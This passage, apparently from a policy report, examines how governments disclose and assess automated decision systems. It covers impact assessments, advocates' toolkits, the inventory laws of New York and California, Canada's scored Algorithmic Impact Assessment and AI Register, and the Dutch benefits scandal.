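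A human rights assessment for Facebook shows how much the two can differ. The company commissioned the study in 2018, after criticism of its role in the violence in Myanmar that had driven more than half a million Rohingya into Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and reported effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression, but never used the word "refugee".

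Reisman and colleagues foresaw much of this. They warned that without oversight an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget", and they acknowledged that officials tend to record effects on the dominant culture and miss those on marginalised groups. They cited a highway plan in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment failed to anticipate that the road would further isolate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents later won a settlement worth millions of dollars. A comment period lets such residents describe the harm in advance. Outside researchers can measure things the agency did not, and a court or oversight body can hear complaints that the agency ignored a serious concern.

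In principle, these safeguards answer the criticism fairly well if legislators adopt all of them. The right to comment does little on its own, because an agency can read every objection and buy the software anyway. Watkins and colleagues argue that taking part in an assessment is not the same as accountability to the public, and that harms can be assessed without being addressed.

The right to challenge matters most. According to Data & Society, decades of lawsuits have refined what counts as an adequate environmental assessment, and the Dakota Access oil pipeline faced setbacks in 2020 after courts found its assessment inadequate. However, litigation is expensive, and American courts have not reliably protected Black, Brown and Indigenous communities. Governments also have the most reason to leave this right out, because an enforceable challenge could force an agency to give up its system,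 while a self-assessment takes only some staff time.

### Toolkits for advocates

In October 2018 the AI Now Institute published the *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit*, a companion for people who want to question a system without waiting for their government to adopt the whole impact assessment procedure. The toolkit is for legal and policy advocates, who may know a great deal about welfare or policing but little about software. It takes its term "automated decision system" from New York City's task force on the subject.

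Part of the toolkit prepares advocates for arguments they will meet. If an official objects that human decision-makers are biased too, advocates can reply that software can spread a bias on a much larger scale and make it look scientific. If the official offers the source code, advocates should also ask for the model or the training data, because the code of a machine-learning system usually does not reveal the rules it has learned.

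The toolkit also explains why an official's claim that a system is fair may be true by one measure and false by another. Suppose a court uses software to label defendants in two groups of 100, and police later rearrest 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk are rearrested and 10% of those labelled low-risk, so the labels mean the same for everyone. These figures imply that the software labelled 60 people high-risk in the first group and 20 in the second. Of the 60 people in the first group who were not rearrested, 24 had a high-risk label, or 40%. In the second group it was 8 out of 80, or 10%. A court could truthfully report that the labels mean the same in both groups without mentioning this difference. No software can equalise both measures unless the groups have the same rearrest rate or the predictions are perfect.

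To help advocates find systems, the toolkit describes 17 kinds that governments use, from child-risk scores to parole assessments, and names known vendors for many of them. It also supplies a model records request, written for state branches of the American Civil Liberties Union. The request's 13 items include source code and manuals, training data, anonymised inputs and outputs, any audits, vendor agreements, evidence of how staff use the results, and records of any public discussion before the purchase. Some agencies will probably reply that the vendor holds the documents, so advocates should be ready to appeal.

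Requests of this kind were hard to target in 2018. When students at the University of Maryland asked governments in all fifty states about algorithms that assess criminal risk, they sometimes had to explain to officials what such algorithms were. Reisman and colleagues hoped that published assessments would show requesters which systems each agency used.

Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, published seven years later in December 2025, notes that more governments have set up algorithm registers but that official databases are often incomplete. It therefore advises investigators to begin by finding out which systems exist, using procurement notices, government strategies, job advertisements and interviews with the people affected. It also suggests data protection requests, which the older toolkit leaves out. In some countries, people have a legal right to demand the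 information an organisation holds about them, which can reveal what data a system uses.

The two toolkits have different aims. The AI Now Institute offers model contract clauses that require a vendor to test accuracy for different groups, report known flaws and promise not to sue researchers who examine the system. The clauses could make a system more accountable without stopping its use. Amnesty International writes for journalists and community groups as well as professional advocates, and much of its advice is about ending systems that violate human rights. It bases its case on treaties that already bind governments, so campaigners do not have to wait for new rules on AI.

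Amnesty's advice also reflects several years of investigations, some of which produced little. Before starting, a group should check that it can get enough information, that affected people want the work done and that someone will have time to campaign or sue afterwards. The group should split long records requests into shorter ones, since officials can refuse a request that would take too long to answer. In some countries, even asking about a system may put people at risk.

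In the toolkit, the method of investigation depends on the material available. Investigators who have the model and its data, as in Rotterdam, can test the system directly. If they have only the source code, as in an investigation of a French welfare score, they can rebuild the system and run invented claimants through it. If the agency refuses to release any of this, they can ask for its decisions about different groups, records of whether those decisions were correct, and data for comparison, such as cases that officials chose at random.

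The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used outcome data of this kind to study a Swedish system that selected benefit claimants for fraud investigations. They found that it disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. After they published their findings, Sweden's data protection authority opened an investigation, which Amnesty reports led to the system's closure.

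In September 2020 Amnesty asked New York's police for records of how they had used face recognition on Black Lives Matter protesters. The police refused, and in July 2021 Amnesty and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, sued. Meanwhile, more than 7,000 volunteers mapped the city's cameras from street images, and Amnesty submitted the results to the court as evidence of public interest. In August 2022 the court ordered the police to release thousands of records, and Amnesty had received nearly 2,700 of them by the time it published the toolkit. The order did not limit the use of face recognition.

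## New York and California: disclosure laws that turn on definitions

The AI Now Institute wanted agencies to publish their own definitions of an automated decision system so that outsiders could contest them. In New York and California, lawmakers and central technology offices wrote the definitions, but agencies still judged which of their own systems qualified, and most said that none did.

### New York City's first bill and its replacement

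In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City Council member, introduced a bill covering agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. According to the summary in the Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill*, the bill would have required these agencies to publish the algorithms' source code and test the algorithms on data that members of the public submitted. A researcher could have submitted data for two invented claimants who differed only in their address and compared the results. Education Week (2017) pointed out that the bill would not have stopped any agency from using an algorithm.

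The council rewrote the bill before passing it that December, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 without the mayor's signature. The final text, New York City Council's *Automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), contains neither duty. It created a task force to recommend how the city could explain automated decisions to the people affected, check systems for unequal effects and publish enough information for outsiders to assess them. The law gave the task force no power to demand information from agencies, and the city did not have to follow its advice.

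### The dispute over spreadsheets

Local Law 49 defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that agencies use to make or assist in making decisions. Read literally, this includes a spreadsheet in which a clerk adds up a claimant's income. Mayor Bill de Blasio convened the task force in May 2018, and its members included officials from the police, schools and other agencies, as well as academics and civil rights advocates. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) reports that for the first several months the members could not agree on how broad the definition should be or whether a spreadsheet could qualify.

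A spreadsheet that ranks families for shelter places can do as much harm as a machine-learning model, but nobody wanted a list of every spreadsheet in city government. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes an outside member of the task force, who wrote that they had repeatedly argued for a broad definition under which a tool's purpose would help determine whether it counted.

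The city did not give the task force a list of its actual systems, which would have let members test each definition on real cases. One reason the mayor's office gave was that it had no clear definition of which technologies to include, according to a press story that Low (2019) reposted on his blog. Without those examples, the task force could not settle the definition. At a public forum on 30 April 2019, almost a year after the work began, members confirmed that they still had no list (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2019).

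That April the AI Now Institute published its own list of systems it believed the city was using, and MuckRock, a news organisation that specialises in records requests, asked the city for documents about those systems.

In its November report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) recommended that the city build its capacity to manage automated systems, broaden public discussion of them and give someone formal responsibility for them. Its members did not agree on every issue. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2020) complained to the council that New Yorkers had learned little about how the city used such systems. The task force's own members had struggled to find this out.

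In December 2019 a coalition of advocates and researchers published *Confronting Black Boxes*, edited by Richardson (2019). It is a shadow report, a review of an official process by organisations outside government. The coalition prepared it in anticipation of the official report, so it does not formally review that document. The shadow report examines how the city ran the process and gives detailed recommendations to different institutions. The "black boxes" of the title are both the city's procedures and its software.

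### What agencies report under Local Law 35

De Blasio responded by creating the post of algorithms officer to collect reports from agencies. In 2020 the agencies reported 23 tools, and the city published 16 of them, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). De Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, abolished the post in 2022, but the council preserved the annual reports through Local Law 35 of 2022. Agencies now describe each tool's purpose, the data it uses and any vendor's role, according to the *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*.

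New York City agencies must report a tool only if it uses machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method, and makes or assists policy decisions that materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's latest report, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), lists 86 tools in use in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported at least one tool.

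The entries can be informative. Child welfare officials use one model to rank about 50,000 investigations a year by the likelihood of severe harm to a child, and a quality team reviews roughly 3,000 of the highest-scoring cases. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. The officials trained the model on about 815,000 past observations and tested it on another 205,000. They left the test results out of the entry, so readers cannot tell from it how often the model is wrong or whether it is wrong more often about some families. The entry also does not offer families a way to object.

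Some agencies have listed tools that barely matter. City & State (2026) found an entry for a free version of Google's Gemini that staff had used to draw the icon for a noise-complaint app. The police listed three tools. The probation department reported algorithmic tools in 2020, but the city left them out of its public report. For 2025, the department reported none, and a reader cannot tell whether it has stopped using such tools or now interprets the three tests differently.

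Officials told a council hearing in October 2024 that agencies certify their own reports and that the technology office cannot independently verify all of them, according to citymeetings.nyc's summary, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

### The comptroller's audit and the new city office

A 2023 audit by New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, looked beyond the list and examined AI at four city agencies between 2019 and 2022. None had a formal policy for tracking its tools' purposes or results, and only the child welfare agency kept detailed records. The education department had not reported software that writes personalised lesson plans. The buildings department told the auditors that it was not responsible for AI used by the private inspectors it approves to examine façades. Tools still being piloted could go undisclosed.

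DiNapoli's follow-up in August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations. The unfinished work includes rules for approving tools and procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. Officials still disagreed about what counted as AI, eight years after the task force first met. DiNapoli told City & State that the city had no complete inventory and no formal way to hear public concerns (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). A spokesperson for the technology office replied that its latest list was the longest yet.

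The city council has also tried to have someone outside the agencies check their technology. In April 2025 it passed bills on police surveillance technology, one of which lets the city's Department of Investigation demand an itemised list of all the surveillance technology the police use (New York City Council, *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package*, 2025). In November it unanimously passed the GUARD Act, which City & State (2025) counts as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. The act creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyse agencies' tools and take corrective action (New York City Council, 2025). The act's sponsor says the office will also investigate complaints and take over responsibility for Local Law 35 (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office*, 2025).

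This would be the city's first real departure from self-reporting. The office was due by June 2026. In late August, City & State reported that the budget included six positions for it, but that City Hall had announced nothing further about its work.

### New York State and the LOADinG Act

A separate law, the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act), covers state agencies. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 required human review of automated decisions in certain functions, required impact assessments for the governor and legislature, and protected state employees. Hochul signed a substantial revision two months later. The amending text from the New York State Senate provides for a public inventory of the state's AI and disclosure of automated tools used in employment decisions.

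The legislature then expanded the act, and Hochul signed the expansion in December 2025. A February 2026 amendment repealed part of the expansion and narrowed disclosure again, but extended the job protections to local government workers. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the law, concludes in *New York's LOADinG Act* that lawmakers kept weakening the rules on governing AI while strengthening those on jobs. The sequence of amendments supports that conclusion.

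New York published its first inventory on 30 December 2025 under an older policy on AI. It lists 19 programs from only 13 of about 100 agencies. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, compared the inventory with contract records and agencies' own publicity. She found that the motor vehicles department had listed a translation tool but not the facial recognition it has used against fraud since 2010. The homeland security division had listed Dataminr, a threat-monitoring program, but the State Police, which also uses it, did not appear in the inventory.

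Agencies had to list AI that "directly impacts the public", a phrase open to interpretation. An agency may regard software that flags a case for investigation as an internal tool, even if the person under investigation thinks it directly affects the public. The rules also let agencies ask to withhold entries on privacy or safety grounds, and the state has not revealed how many did. The director of its technology office guessed that this was why the list was "smaller than it should be". The next list is due on 30 December 2026.

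### California's first inventory

California ordered an inventory of high-risk automated systems in Assembly Bill 302, which became law in October 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps or replaces an official's judgement about people. A system is high-risk if the decision it helps make or makes itself has "a legal or similarly significant effect", with examples including housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The law excludes calculators and databases and does not apply to the courts or the University of California.

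The California Department of Technology asked 204 agencies about high-risk automated decision systems. Of the 198 that replied, none reported having one, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

Reporters at CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers the state government, responded by pointing to two well-known systems. California's prisons use COMPAS, the risk score at issue in the *Loomis* case, to help determine what prisoners need when they enter and leave. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for fraud. After using the scores, the department paused payments to 1.1 million people over the Christmas holidays in 2020. A state analysis later found that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

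The employment department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, so its answer could conceivably have been true for the year in question. That is harder to argue for COMPAS, which the prisons had used for at least a decade. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said that agencies had to interpret the law themselves and that his department knew only what they reported. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers agencies that need help with interpretation to their own lawyers. But its first example of a reportable system is software that recommends whether to approve a claim for benefits.

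Legislative staff seemed to read similar words quite differently. When a member proposed risk assessments for state algorithms that make "consequential" decisions, three staff analyses put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Estimates that high suggest that the state did have such systems.

### What the second inventory added

In the next inventory, published in June 2026, four agencies reported six systems in use, one in development and one they had dropped. The table draws on the entries in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) for the six systems in use.

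| System | What its output affects | What the agency discloses about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Which rehabilitation programmes a prisoner is referred to | Outside researchers validate it periodically |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Access to programmes and level of parole supervision | A university has revalidated the scoring |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Sanctions for parole violations and discharge from parole | Staff test that inputs trigger the intended recommendation |
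| Proctorio | Whether a student is suspected of cheating in an exam | Nothing |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | Whether a student is suspected of using AI for an essay | Outside studies found false positives, especially for non-native English |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Whether a benefit claimant must supply more information | Staff monitor false positives with the vendor |

No entry gives an error rate, and the employment department does not mention the 2020 pause. Still, a prisoner's lawyer could find it useful to learn that a top score on the static assessment bars a person from two community re-entry programmes. The lawyer could also learn that the prison department cannot change an automated score, so the prisoner has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

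The technology department said it had examined agencies' answers more closely for the second inventory, which made the list longer, Khari Johnson reported in CalMatters' *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. But the department interviewed only agencies that had reported a system, not the many that had reported none. Six agencies withdrew seven systems after reconsidering the definition. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, researchers at UCLA and Georgetown, had already requested the data behind the first inventory and received a spreadsheet with "no" entered for every agency. In CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they name two systems still missing from the second inventory. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the "risk" of patients on Medi-Cal, the state's health programme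 for people on low incomes.

The press coverage may well have led officials to list COMPAS and the fraud scores, since both appeared a year after CalMatters asked about them, but there is no sign that it changed how either system works. The only system an agency dropped was a chatbot that screened job applicants for a university campus. Its use ended in October 2025, eight months before the public could read about it.

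### How a definition can end the process

Under self-reporting, a system reaches the public list only if the agency decides that the software uses a listed method, that it helps to make a decision and that the decision matters enough to people. Otherwise, the pressure argument fails at the first of its five steps. Listing a system brings paperwork and possibly bad publicity, while Copeland and Glaberson found no penalty in California for leaving one out. US federal agencies face a similar temptation when they reclassify their systems.

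Reporters could contradict California's first inventory because COMPAS and the unemployment scores were already notorious. A little-known system in a small agency would probably have stayed hidden, even though the public most needs an inventory for systems like that.

A broader definition would not be enough. Local Law 49's definition was about as broad as possible, and the city cited that breadth as a reason not to produce a list. Making agencies explain their negative answers in public would help more. California did this in 2026 for the seven withdrawn systems, so readers can dispute the reasons. The state's health data agency, for example, removed a funding portal because, it said, the portal uses no machine learning, statistics or analytics to determine eligibility. That may be a correct reading of the law, but it shows that a program that refuses people money by a fixed rule can fall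 outside the law. A central office could also check agencies' answers against contracts, much as Zou did.

### The agencies' case for a narrow scope

Agencies have good reasons not to list everything. Most of the systems that California's agencies withdrew seem harmless. They include two tools for studying traffic, a program that protects computers from attack and a camera system whose automated features were switched off. If a register gave each of these a full entry, readers would have to search through them to find the fraud scores. The app icon in New York's list is a small example of this problem.

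Definitions based on the technology also become too broad as ordinary office software adds AI. A duty to report every use of AI could soon cover most of what an agency does. A duty tied to significant decisions about people avoids this, and California's law already has roughly that duty. The problem in California was that each agency applied the test to itself, and no one checked the agencies that reported nothing.

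The security argument is weaker when agencies use it to hide that a system exists. In 2025 California's employment department refused to confirm that it still used the Thomson Reuters software, saying the information might help criminals. A year later it published the vendor's name, the system's purpose and the kinds of data the system uses, including the location of claimants' phones, but withheld the scoring rules.

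## Canada: a scored impact assessment and a federal register

California and New York City asked agencies to list their systems. Canada's federal government also requires departments to study a system's likely effects on people and publish the results before using it. The minister Jane Philpott launched this rule, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in March 2019 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians*, 2019). The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, can amend the directive without a vote in Parliament.

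The directive relies on an impact assessment, like the AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal, but the Canadian assessment produces a score. Departments answer a long questionnaire, and the total determines how much notice, outside review and human involvement the system needs.

### Whom and what the directive covers

The directive binds about 97 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The tax agency is exempt under its own statute, and the armed forces and national security systems are also outside the directive. Departments need not assess a system they built or bought before April 2020 unless they have changed it significantly since, for example by using it on a new group of people. Routine maintenance does not count as a significant change.

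A system is covered if it makes or supports an administrative decision at any stage, even if an officer has the final say. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a permit, a benefit or entry to Canada. The guide's examples include software that summarises a client's information for officers who are judging eligibility, so a Canadian department could hardly argue that a tool like Britain's asylum summariser was exempt because it only helped officers. Pilots are also covered if they affect real clients.

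Software falls outside the directive if it does not replace or assist anyone's judgement. The guide's example is a program that applies a minimum age of 18 set by regulation. This sensibly excludes calculators, but it also exempts programs that refuse benefit claims by comparing income with a legal limit, even though errors in such programs can be costly.

### How the score works

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (what the department has done to manage the risk). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the points available.

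| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System, including who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its results | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data, including any personal information | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
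| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation, such as bias checks and appeals | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up its points in the six risk areas to get the raw impact score, and adds up its mitigation points separately. If it has at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise, the raw score stands. The resulting "current score", as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate impact) up to 50%, Level III (high impact) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high impact) anything above that.

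Suppose a department assesses a system that scores benefit claimants for fraud risk, and its answers earn 14 points for the project, 10 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 27 for impact and 30 for data. The raw impact score is 95, which is 56% of 169, so the system starts at Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, or 79% of the maximum, it gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. With one more point, it passes 80% and can deduct 14.25 from the raw score. That leaves 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II.

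That single point matters because a human must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. It could come from almost any kind of mitigation. A department could pass the 80% mark without consulting anybody, since the measures other than consultation are worth 67 of the 77 points, or 87%.

The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and a system with the maximum raw score would remain at Level IV. Adding up the risk areas causes a more serious problem, because low scores elsewhere can offset a grave effect on people. A system that scored all 60 points for impact and type of decision would still be at Level II if it scored no more than 24 of the other 109 risk points.

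Departments that don't know an answer are told to choose the option with the lowest score. This gives them little or no credit on mitigation questions, but on risk questions it rewards them for not knowing by lowering their raw score. If the invented department could not answer questions that would have added 12 of its 95 points, its raw score would be 83, or 49%, and the system would be at Level II without any mitigation.

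### What each level requires

The table gives the main requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | The same, plus published documentation on the system | As Level III |
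| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone | The system can decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Reasons given to each client who is refused | As Level II | As Level II |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

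Peer review involves someone from outside the project, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before using the system. This gives critical readers a better source than the department's own description. But the department chooses the reviewer, who can be a paid contractor, and under the 2023 version it could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting a reviewer.

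Level I systems receive very little scrutiny. One of them helps process employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, by identifying claims that recalculation would not change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this system show a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, with no deduction. The department therefore did not have to arrange a peer review or notify claimants. The low level is easy to defend if the predictions are right, and officers do recalculate a claim when the claimant asks about it. But a claimant who does not know that software set the case aside may have no reason to ask.

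### Missing assessments and weak enforcement

Departments must post their final assessments on the government's Open Government Portal. There seems to be no official figure for how many systems need one, so outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of the federal register, cites a count by the Starling Centre at Western University in Ontario that found a publicly available government assessment for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. The count shows how rarely the public can look up an official assessment of a Canadian system, but it is a poor measure of compliance because some of the 303 tools may belong to bodies that the directive does not bind or may predate April 2020.

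The best-known doubtful case is Chinook, which the immigration department described in court as only a visual display. That is a weak reason for not assessing a system, because the Secretariat's current scope guide lists "presenting information from multiple sources to an officer" as an activity the directive covers. Whether Chinook needs an assessment would also depend on when the department built it and how much it has changed.

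The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out that the process relies on this self-assessment. The office of the government's chief information officer, part of the Secretariat, maintains the questionnaire, helps departments answer it and oversees their compliance. The 2023 directive let the Treasury Board respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows, but set no specific penalty for failing to publish.

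People affected by a decision can use any existing appeals, and departments must tell them about these. The directive gives no one a procedure for contesting the assessment itself, so a researcher who thinks a department has understated its score can complain but cannot force a new calculation. It also has no public comment period. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when objections would be easiest to act on, but only has to publish the version it completes just before launch. Canada goes further than the AI Now Institute did in one respect, by requiring a body outside the department to approve a Level IV system before it can start.

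### What the reviews changed

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat was supposed to review the directive every two years, and by 2024 it was on its fourth review. The third review, finished in April 2023, widened the directive's scope and required departments to explain why they wanted to automate. The Secretariat had consulted on it in advance, and participants called for a public register of systems, stronger oversight, and assessments that were better and easier to find.

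The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) addressed oversight by proposing that a senior official sign a summary confirming that a system met the directive's requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview of these reports. Departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and every occasion on which staff overrode the system, and would use these records to correct faults. The override records would be very useful to outside critics, but the proposal did not require departments to publish them.

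Other proposals affected what the public would learn. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending notice to Level I systems. Clients who were refused would learn the main factors behind the system's output and how officers had used it. But the Secretariat also proposed dropping the duty to release government-owned source code, arguing that no other federal software still had to meet it. It also suggested a list of unacceptable uses, such as policing people solely on a predicted crime score.

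The Secretariat updated the directive in the summer of 2025, as the advertising trade body IAB Canada reported at the time in its *Policy Summer Reading List*. Later official guidance reflects several of the proposals. Departments must now formally approve their assessments as well as publish them, and the scope guide no longer lists the auditor general, the privacy commissioner and other officers of Parliament as exempt.

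### The federal AI Register

On 28 November 2025, Canada launched the public register that participants in the third review had asked for. It listed more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, at stages from early research to full use, but left out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell-checkers. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the register would show Canadians where and how the government uses AI, and help departments plan, avoid duplicating work and find efficiencies. The minister, Shafqat Ali, called it an important step in building public trust.

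The register and the directive cover different systems. The register lists AI whether or not it affects a decision about anyone, so it includes translation software and chatbots for staff. The directive covers simple rule-based systems as well as AI, but only if they contribute to an administrative decision. A system in the register therefore may not need an impact assessment, and a system with an assessment may not appear in the register.

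The government had promised more than it delivered. Under the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the register was to include how each model was trained, how departments measured its success, and what they did about quality, bias and accountability. But to meet the official requirement for completion, the government only had to publish a minimal version "using existing data and information". The Secretariat compiled what it had, asked departments to verify it and marked the commitment complete in December 2025.

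Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, describes this version as a conversation starter for a public consultation that ran until 31 March 2026. Each entry had 23 data fields, many of them repeating the same information in English and French. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the fields cover a system's purpose, developer, main users, status and data sources, and whether users are told about the system. The entries did not link to impact assessments, even where a department had published one, so anyone interested in the employment insurance system had to know that there was a 20-page assessment elsewhere on the portal.

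### What the entries leave out

Das, Tessono, Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed and Shion Guha, all at the University of Toronto, analysed the English text of all 409 entries. They counted the answers in fields with fixed categories, such as a system's status and main users. They then coded the descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, covering the algorithm and its data, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion of the staff who use it. One researcher coded the entries first, then all four discussed and revised the codes. They also treated regularly missing information as a finding.

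Government employees were the main users in 86.3% of entries. The study's abstract describes these systems as "deployed internally", which is a little imprecise, because only 39% of all systems were in production and 44% were still in development. Systems used personal information in 21.4% of entries, and another 24.4% did not specify their data practices.

Systems used only inside government can still affect the public. Border officers use a program called SSAName3 to search for names and flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 government collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review a match. A traveller's lawyer cannot tell from the register whether a flag obliges an officer to act or only advises them.

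Much of the register has the same gap. Entries often say that a human makes the final decision, but seldom how free that person is to disagree with the software. They rarely mention training, even for systems whose users must interpret probabilities or check generated text. Some entries acknowledge uncertainty by calling a system a pilot or an experiment. Others stress reliability, and many describe error-prone tasks such as classification without mentioning errors.

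These findings are less precise than the user figures. The researchers did not count how many entries omit training or uncertainty, and they did not calculate how often independent coders would agree, an omission common in this kind of interpretive work. A department whose entry doesn't describe training may still train its staff. But anyone can check the basic complaint against the list of fields, none of which covers error rates, staff training or the point at which a person reviews the result.

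The register may also omit whole systems. It includes 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies, though some of the others may use no AI that qualifies. Chinook is not listed under that name, but Das and colleagues say it may appear under another. Applicants and lawyers know the software as Chinook, so an entry under a different name would be little use to them.

### Visibility and the means to contest

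Das and colleagues conclude that registers of this kind risk "offering visibility without contestability". The entries support this conclusion, because someone refused a visa cannot learn from the register whether software handled the application, what it got wrong or where to complain.

The government could reasonably reply that contesting decisions was not among the register's announced aims, and that the directive already deals with explanations and appeals. But that reply depends on people being able to get from a register entry to the protections in the directive, and the missing links to impact assessments make that hard. The government could also reasonably say that a rough first version, published to gather comments, should not be judged as a finished product. This early stage explains why so many fields are thin.

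The register does better at helping departments avoid duplicated work. An official planning a chatbot can see that the broadcasting regulator has built one called CANChat, and that several other departments have adopted or adapted it. Those departments shared the software before the register existed, so this is not evidence that the register saves money, but the register does make similar projects much easier to find.

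Even for this purpose, officials need some of the information that critics want. A department deciding whether to borrow another's software has to know how often it fails and how much training staff need to use it. Otherwise, it may repeat a project that has already gone badly elsewhere. Scassa suggests recording whether systems have reduced workloads or generated complaints, and linking to any published audits. These additions would help both managers and critics, so they are easier to argue for than a form designed only for the government's opponents.

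So far, the government has responded most clearly to outside comment by changing the rules. Participants in the third review asked for a register and stronger oversight, and the government later acted on both. Neither the Secretariat's account of its reviews nor the study by Das and colleagues describes a department changing or dropping a system because someone read its assessment or register entry.

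## The Netherlands: public registers after a benefits scandal

The Dutch national register followed a scandal, whereas Canada's came out of a policy review. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted a fraud-detection system, the risk classification model, for a childcare benefit introduced in 2005. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model had self-learning elements and profiled applicants who were supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate claims. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families went into debt and some fell into poverty. The algorithm's use became public in 2019, and the government resigned in 2021.

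Software was only part of the cause. Dutch politicians had made benefit fraud a prominent issue in the 1980s and 1990s and toughened enforcement and penalties. The tax authority applied that harsh regime to parents. A public description of the model might have led someone to ask whom it selected, but it would not have changed how harshly officials treated parents they suspected.

Disclosure nevertheless became a large part of the official response. The House of Representatives called for a national register of algorithms. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on a government website, calls the register one of the most crucial tools for regaining public trust and uses the scandal to explain its existence.

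### The first registers and the dispute over them

Amsterdam and Helsinki had already opened their own small registers in September 2020. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, counted five entries in Helsinki, mainly for chatbots, and three in Amsterdam. Amsterdam's three systems checked whether drivers had paid for parking, sorted residents' complaints about public spaces, and estimated the probability that someone was illegally letting a home to tourists.

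Less than a month after the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised both registers in an editorial letter. He hoped they would help people see AI as an ordinary public utility, and he argued that the possibility of being watched is enough to improve how cities use it. In this version of the case for public pressure, agencies take more care even before anyone complains.

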